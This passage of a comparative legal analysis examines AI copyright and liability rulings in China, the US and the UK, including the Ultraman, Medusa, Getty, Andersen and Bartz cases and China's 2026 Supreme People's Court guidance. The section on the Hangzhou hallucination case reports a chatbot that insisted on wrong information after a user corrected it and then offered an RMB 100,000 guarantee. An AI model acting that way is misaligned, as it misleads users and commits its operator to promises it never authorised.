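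In August 2024, Orrick let much more of the case proceed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* sets out direct claims against all four companies, and inducement claims against Stability and Runway for giving Stable Diffusion away. The artists object to the copying during training, and they also argue that Stable Diffusion contains their works, so distributing or using the model copies them again. Loeb & Loeb's *Andersen v. Stability* (2024) explains that Orrick allowed this theory even if the model holds the works only as mathematical representations. Judge Smith rejected a comparable argument about the model weights in Getty's case, but she had heard evidence at trial, whereas Orrick had to accept the artists' plausible allegations as true.

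The artists' inducement claim relied partly on a remark by Stability's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. Stability answered that one remark did not show an intention to promote infringement. Considering the remark with the other allegations, Judge Orrick thought it plausible that Stable Diffusion produces infringing copies when people use it and that Stability had designed it to do so.

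That part of the order may not last. Orrick applied *Grokster*, which remains good law, but he inferred much of the intent from the model's design. After *Cox*, design alone is enough only if the product has no substantial lawful use, and Stability said the artists did not dispute that Stable Diffusion has such uses. The artists may need better evidence of encouragement than the chief executive's remark, though their direct claims do not require such evidence.

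PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the next major hearing is on 29 September 2027. At that hearing, Judge Orrick will consider whether the artists may sue on behalf of a larger group and whether he can decide any claims without a trial. He has not set a trial date.

### Getty's watermarks

British law offers less to compare, because Getty withdrew its copyright claim over Stable Diffusion's output during the trial. Judge Smith therefore did not decide whether Stability or the user is responsible when the model generates a close copy of a photograph.

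Stable Diffusion had in the past generated some pictures bearing Getty's watermark. *Getty Image Loses Copyright Infringement Claim Against Stability AI* (Keeling, 2025) explains that this infringed Getty's trade marks in limited circumstances, where the pictures could confuse customers. Stability argued that responsibility lay elsewhere, but Smith held the company responsible, rather than the user who typed the prompt, because Stability had ultimate control over the training data.

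This seems to be the opposite of the Hangzhou ruling, in which the users were the direct infringers, but the facts account for much of the difference. Stability's training caused the watermarks to appear, whereas the Hangzhou users chose Ultraman and supplied the pictures. Trade mark law also concerns the use of a sign in the course of trade, so Smith's finding does not settle who copies a work under copyright law.

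### The Hangzhou facts under American and British law: an analysis

No American or British court appears to have ruled on a platform like the one in Hangzhou, so its liability in either country can only be predicted. The comparison here assumes that the platform had operated in both countries with the same users and homepage, and that nobody had complained before the lawsuit. In all three countries, users who published close copies of Ultraman would probably be direct infringers, subject to any defence such as fair use.

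In the US, the owner could first argue that the platform made the pictures, since its system generated them. American courts often require that the defendant, rather than its customer, caused the copying. The users picked the character, supplied the training pictures and typed the prompts, so this argument is weaker here than it is against Midjourney, which trained its own model.

A contributory claim would depend on how the Ultraman pictures came to appear under "Recommendations" and "IP Works" on the homepage. If employees chose them, the owner could compare this with MiniMax's advertising. If software put them there automatically, there would be little evidence of encouragement. The platform as a whole has many lawful uses, so the owner might follow the NVIDIA case and focus on the Ultraman LoRA models. But users had made those models, with a training tool that works equally well on a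 person's own drawings.

Vicarious liability may be the copyright owner's best argument under American law. In a recent case against eBay, a court held that the ability to remove listings did not by itself prove control over the sellers (*eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim*, Eric Goldman's blog). The Hangzhou platform had more control than eBay, because both training and generation took place on its service. The owner would still have to show that the platform profited directly from the infringement. The appeals court in *Cox* held that Cox did not profit directly from its subscribers' infringement, so the owner would want evidence that Ultraman attracted paying members.

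The American claim might well survive a motion to dismiss, but the owner would need to prove more than it did in Hangzhou.

The British outcome is harder to predict. UK law makes it an infringement to authorise someone else's copying, but supplying the means to copy is not enough. In 1988, the House of Lords held that Amstrad had not authorised illegal copying by selling a twin-cassette recorder that made such copying easy. In 2010, the High Court found against Newzbin, a website that helped members find pirated films. The judge considered the site's relationship with its members, whether it supplied the means of infringement, whether infringement was inevitable, how much control the site kept and what it did to prevent infringement.

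Several of these considerations count against the Hangzhou platform, which supplied the tools, kept control of the service and took few precautions. Its "IP Works" heading also somewhat resembles Newzbin's film categories. In the platform's favour, infringement was not inevitable, and many users presumably made lawful pictures. Smith's reasoning about watermarks might also help it, because the users controlled the Ultraman training data. An English court could plausibly decide either way, though it would probably find the platform's position weaker than Amstrad's.

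If the company had advertised its service as a way to make your own Ultraman pictures, it would probably be liable in China, the US and the UK. If a user had instead copied an obscure illustrator's character and shared the model by private link, the company would probably escape liability in all three, since even a Chinese court would struggle to find that it should have known about the copying. The countries differ most over a platform that does not encourage infringement but leaves obvious examples on display. A Chinese court can treat that as fault, while an American court needs evidence of intent, or of both control over the infringement and direct profit from it.

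## What observers conclude about China's courts

Commentators on the Hangzhou Ultraman case often also describe how Chinese courts treat AI in general, drawing on copyright cases in Guangzhou and Shanghai and a Hangzhou ruling about a chatbot's wrong answer. Many wrote before September 2026, when the Supreme People's Court issued its first guidance on AI disputes.

### Lenient on training, strict on output

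A common view is that Chinese courts are lenient about AI training and strict about output in order to protect a young industry. CMS found both standards in the Hangzhou judgment. Foerg addresses the motive in the Kluwer Copyright Blog post on the Guangzhou case, arguing that AI's strategic importance is at the core of that decision.

The Guangzhou defendant ran a website that passed its users' requests to another company's image model. When a user asked for Ultraman, the site returned a picture that closely resembled the character. On 8 February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court held that the site had itself infringed the rights to reproduce and adapt Ultraman. The site also lacked the proper complaint channel, the warnings to users against infringement and the labels on AI-generated pictures that the court thought China's 2023 rules on generative AI services required. The claimant sought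 RMB 300,000 and received RMB 10,000.

Most of the court's reasons for the low award concerned this particular site, which offered the pictures only to paying members and had tried to block them once the claimant sued. The court also wrote that "it is unwise to overburden service providers with their duties" while the industry is young. It refused to order the deletion of Ultraman material from the training data because, on Foerg's account, the pictures came from the other company's service. Workers' Daily's *给AI训练“喂语料”，版权账怎么算？* (2026), a report on the dispute over training data, attributes the refusal to a lack of direct evidence that the defendant had trained on Ultraman; neither explanation amounts to leniency on training.

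The court was demanding about output. The site had blocked the word "Ultraman", but users could still get pictures by typing "Tiga", the name of a character in the series. Cai and Qiu report that the court ordered further filtering to stop the service from generating close copies.

Liu Xiaochun, who directs an internet law centre at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defends starting with output on policy grounds. She told Workers' Daily that infringing output is easier to see and its harm easier to measure, and that dealing with it first gives the industry time to work out how to train lawfully. She thinks imposing every duty at the training stage would burden smaller companies with the cost of checking rights. She proposes amending the Copyright Law or its implementing regulations so that using works solely for training does not infringe, as long as the use is not aimed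 at a particular work. Her proposal suggests that Chinese courts have not already settled the matter in developers' favour.

Rights holders want the opposite. Zhang Hongbo, who runs the China Written Works Copyright Society, told the same newspaper that companies training commercially on protected works should get a licence first and pay a reasonable fee. Because finding millions of owners is costly, he proposes blanket licensing through collective societies like his own. This would help only with works whose owners the societies represent. In May 2026, 22 publishing and media organisations also called for "authorisation first, use afterwards", and one publisher now prints a ban on AI training in some of its books.

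Some lawyers advising AI companies are cautious too. Ye, Zhao and Lu (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, warned in April that loading works onto servers and storing them for training may well infringe the reproduction right.

The best evidence that Chinese courts want to protect the AI industry is a statement by Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court. Dang (2026), in *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care*, reports that he told the national legislature that courts had "accurately grasped the 'margin for error' in technological innovation". This shows general sympathy for the industry, but not how a judge would decide a training case. Leniency on training is also not unique to China, as the US rulings in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* show.

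### Whether China has a settled approach

Li and colleagues conclude that three cases, in Guangzhou, Hangzhou and Shanghai, have established "consistent and industry-oriented" principles. As they read the cases, a platform does not usually infringe copyright directly through what its users generate, has no general duty to review uploads in advance, and is liable for users' infringement only if it was at fault. They add that training may be fair use if it is transformative, uses a reasonable amount of material and does not harm the market for the works.

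MLex's *China's AI copyright rulings diverge on platform fault, align on liability baseline* (2025) reaches a more cautious conclusion, that the Hangzhou and Shanghai courts share a baseline for liability but differ on when a platform is at fault.

The facts of the Shanghai case were very similar to those in Hangzhou. According to Cai and Qiu, a user collected more than twenty pictures of Medusa, a character in the Chinese fantasy franchise *Fights Break Sphere*, and used a platform's training tool to make two LoRA models. The user published and sold the models, which let other people generate close copies of the character. In November 2025, the Jinshan District People's Court held the user liable and cleared the platform. The Shanghai Intellectual Property Court reached the same result on appeal on 29 April 2026.

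| Case | Source of the character | Is the platform liable? | Position on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou Ultraman case | Another company's model could already draw it | Yes, as a direct infringer: RMB 10,000 | No ruling on whether training infringes |
| Hangzhou Ultraman case | Users trained LoRA models on it | Yes, as a contributor: RMB 30,000 | May be fair use (passing remark) |
| Shanghai Medusa case | A user trained LoRA models on it | No | Infringes the reproduction right only when output reproduces the work |

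The Hangzhou and Shanghai rulings differ partly because the platforms behaved differently, and the same rule on fault could produce both results. The Shanghai platform had a reporting button on its model pages, checked models before release and acted promptly once it received a complaint. The Hangzhou platform had done much less before the claimant sued.

The courts also disagreed about how easy such infringement is to notice. The Hangzhou court held the reliability of LoRA models against the platform. The Shanghai appeal court thought that deciding whether a picture was substantially similar to Medusa took considerable judgement, and that ordinary attention would not have revealed the infringement. The reason may be that Ultraman is more recognisable. But a platform that hosts thousands of characters cannot easily predict which ones a judge will consider obvious, so MLex's reading fits the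 cases better than Li and colleagues' does.

The Guangzhou ruling is harder to reconcile with the others because the court held that the website itself did the copying, even though a user had asked for Ultraman and another company's model had generated the image. In Shanghai, the platform's system also generated pictures at users' request, but the court held that the platform had not copied anything itself. The rulings probably differ because the Shanghai user had supplied the character, Medusa. Cai and Qiu obscure this difference when they write that users supplied the training material in all three cases, since the Guangzhou user only typed a prompt.

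The Shanghai court treated training differently from the Hangzhou court. It described the reproduction right as a right over "re-presenting" a work, so copying is complete only when the output lets people perceive the work again. A trained LoRA model holds a statistical compression of the pictures and may never reproduce any of them. If it does not, there is no infringement of the reproduction right, so no fair-use defence is needed.

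The choice between the two courts' approaches could decide a case. Suppose a developer's model never repeats a novelist's sentences but floods the market with competing novels. Under the Hangzhou court's conditions, the novelist could argue that the training unreasonably harmed the copyright owner's interests and so was not fair use. Under the Shanghai court's reasoning, that harm would be irrelevant to a reproduction claim because the model had reproduced nothing. The Shanghai approach is therefore more favorable to developers, but it too has limited support. The user's models in that case did reproduce Medusa, so the court could have upheld the user's liability without deciding what happens when a model reproduces nothing.

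Li and colleagues' principle on training has even less support. They based their discussion of the Shanghai case on the first ruling, and the Hangzhou court's conditions do not include the requirement of a reasonable quantity.

In *Copyright Litigation in China*, Stephens thinks Chinese decisions on AI and copyright are increasingly sophisticated, and he is optimistic about the country's imperfect protection of intellectual property. However, he conflates the two Ultraman cases, reporting that the Guangzhou court found contributory infringement and that its ruling was appealed in Hangzhou. The actual rulings differed on whether the platform infringed directly, so his account makes the case law look more uniform than it is.

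Other experts warn that the lack of a unified legislative framework is making it harder for courts to handle AI disputes (Zhang, 2026, *Surge in AI-related court cases*).

### Speed and the sums at stake

The Guangzhou case took just under a month from filing to judgment, which Foerg calls a record. The Hangzhou court took seven months, and the appeal court ruled two months after the claimant appealed. In Shanghai, the appeal judgment came just under six months after the first ruling. Getty, by contrast, filed its British suit in January 2023 and got a judgment in November 2025. The artists in *Andersen* also sued in 2023, and their next major hearing is in September 2027.

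American courts are sometimes faster. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* sued in August 2024 and had a ruling on fair use ten months later, about as long as the Hangzhou case took to go through both courts. How long a case takes depends on the type of dispute as well as the country. A judge needs much less evidence to compare a picture with Ultraman than to find out how a company built a model from millions of works.

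The sums are much further apart. The two Ultraman awards totaled RMB 40,000, or less than $6,000. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz*. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that a judge has given final approval, with about $101.5 million set aside for the authors' lawyers.

Per work, though, the Anthropic settlement and the Hangzhou award are similar in size. Lou (2026), in *Representative Litigation Settlement Agreements in Artificial Intelligence Copyright Infringement Disputes*, puts the settlement at about $3,000 a book, which implies roughly half a million books. The Hangzhou award was about $4,200 for one character. The American total is so large because the judge let a few authors sue on behalf of everyone whose books were in the pirated collection. US law also allowed damages of up to $150,000 a work for wilful infringement,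 which gave Anthropic a strong reason to settle.

The Hangzhou ruling on platform liability addressed an important legal question despite the small award, since it still seems to have no American or British counterpart.

Lou asks whether Chinese copyright owners could obtain a settlement like the one in *Bartz*. Article 57 of China's Civil Procedure Law already lets representatives sue for a group whose size is not yet known, but people rarely use it in copyright cases. Claims must be "of the same category", a phrase courts have traditionally read narrowly. Lou would read it to cover claims arising from the same downloading and training, even if the works differ in value.

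Membership is another obstacle, because Chinese group members normally have to register to take part. In the American settlement, owners were bound unless they opted out, although they had to file a claim to be paid. Since 2020, special Chinese rules for securities cases have let an investor protection body register investors, who then belong to the group unless they withdraw. For copyright, Lou proposes combining the two approaches. Software would identify the works by book number or digital fingerprint, and owners would come forward to prove their identity and collect payment.

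The statute also requires the people represented to consent to a settlement. A settlement covering half a million works would be impossible if every owner had to sign. Lou would treat silence as consent, provided that owners receive notice, can object at a hearing and can leave the group, and that a judge reviews the terms.

The proposal would need funding. Lou notes that collective societies each cover a limited field and may not represent every owner, and that China currently bars lawyers from charging contingency fees in mass litigation. The proposal looks workable in principle, but judges would have to interpret several rules broadly at once. It also depends on a defendant fearing a loss, and so far no Chinese developer faces damages close to those that threatened Anthropic.

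Lou also argues that such settlements create evidence of a market for training licences, which owners can use against a fair-use defence. *Bartz* does not fit this argument well, because only the piracy claim was left to settle after Judge Alsup's ruling. The $3,000 is therefore little evidence of what a developer would pay to train on a book it had bought.

### Fault and the chatbot's false answer

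The best-supported general conclusion is that a provider's liability depends on fault. In *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*, Song and Wang (2026) find a fault-based framework in another Hangzhou Internet Court decision. The court announced the decision on 29 December 2025, and commentary followed in January 2026. The judgment was not public when Song and Wang wrote, and they do not give its date.

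In early 2025, a man named Liang asked a chatbot about university admissions, and it gave him wrong information about a campus. When he tried to correct it, the chatbot insisted that it was right. It then offered him RMB 100,000 if its information proved wrong and suggested that he go to the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for RMB 9,999.

The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. It held that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a binding promise, and that the chatbot's promise did not express the company's intention. Liang could not reasonably have relied on it. The court also refused to treat the chatbot as a defective product, which would have made the company liable without fault. It classed generative AI as a service and thought strict liability would hold back innovation.

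The remaining question was whether the company had been careless. The court expected strict checks for illegal content, clear warnings that the system could be wrong, and standard industry safeguards, but it did not require every answer to be accurate. The company had met these standards, though the court would demand more of a service giving medical or psychological advice. Liang had also suffered no actual harm, so the ruling is a weak guide to cases where a false answer injures someone.

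The court used the same method in the Hangzhou Ultraman case, where it asked what the platform could reasonably have done. It found the company's precautions adequate in this case but not in the Ultraman case. The Shanghai ruling also follows this pattern. The Guangzhou ruling fits less well because the court found direct infringement, although it also examined the site's precautions. Chinese courts can generally order a direct infringer to stop without finding fault, but they normally must find fault to award damages.

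### The Supreme People's Court's opinions

On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court published 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that these "opinions" are a policy document, not legislation or a formal judicial interpretation. They create no new law but carry considerable practical authority with lower courts.

Under Article 3 of the Supreme People's Court's opinions on AI disputes, published with *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), courts must apply ordinary fault liability unless a statute provides otherwise. They should consider how autonomous and transparent the system is, what precautions its developer or provider took, what was technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the harm. The Hangzhou court used a similar method in both of its AI cases.

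Article 12 deals with output that infringes copyright. Yicai's *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (2026) lists the factors courts must weigh when dividing responsibility between developers, providers and users: the type of service, the nature of the industry, the source of the training data, how involved each party was, what precautions they took and what they earned. A judge could probably use these factors to justify any of the three earlier results, so they will not help much in predicting the next one.

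The rules on evidence change more. Meng (2026) reports in *最高法发布重要《意见》* that Li Jian, head of the court's intellectual property division, explained them at the press conference. An owner suing a developer or provider must first show that the AI system generated the disputed content and that the content is substantially similar to the owner's work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence of where its training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model works.

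Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Yicai that this was the most groundbreaking part of the guidance. China has no American-style discovery, which lets each side demand the other's documents, so the duty could matter a good deal there. The Guangzhou claimant could not prove what the model had learned from, and might have benefited from the duty if it had sued the model's developer. But the duty arises only after the copyright owner has produced similar output, so it would give little help to authors like the *Bartz* plaintiffs, who alleged no such output.

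The guidance does not say whether training on protected works without permission is lawful. Li Jian said the court left out both this question and whether AI-generated material can have copyright because opinions differed greatly during drafting. The omission is more noticeable because Article 6 does address training on personal information. Developers may generally train on information that is already lawfully public, within reasonable limits, unless the person has expressly refused or the use would significantly affect that person's rights.

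Officials who worked on the guidance describe the disagreement in a commentary summarised by Yicai. Supporters of free training compared it to human learning and said that it usually neither reproduces works nor interferes with their normal use. They also thought that finding and paying so many copyright owners would cost too much. Opponents replied that models sometimes do reproduce works or generate competing ones, and that commercial and non-commercial training may deserve different treatment. They added that the existing fair-use provisions do not cover training, which is also Cai and Qiu's objection to the Hangzhou passage.

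The Supreme People's Court included the Hangzhou judgment in its annual report in 2025 but declined to adopt the judgment's view a year and a half later. Although the court did not reject that view either, its decision not to adopt it seriously weakens the claim that Chinese courts have accepted training as fair use.

The drafting history also suggests that the courts don't simply want to protect AI companies. Zhao reports that the court chose fault liability partly to avoid discouraging a young industry. But *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (People's Court Daily, 2026) reports that the court's judicial committee, which reviewed the draft, wanted judges to restrain developers' and providers' pursuit of profit and make them take more responsibility for safety.

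Until the drafters can agree on a rule for the omitted questions, they plan to guide lower courts through reference cases and official answers to judges' queries. The government may set a rule first. On the same day as the guidance, the National Copyright Administration published its plan for 2026 to 2030, which proposes a fair-use system for AI training data, according to the CADE Project's *China sets out copyright plan for 2026–2030 with AI training rules* (2026).
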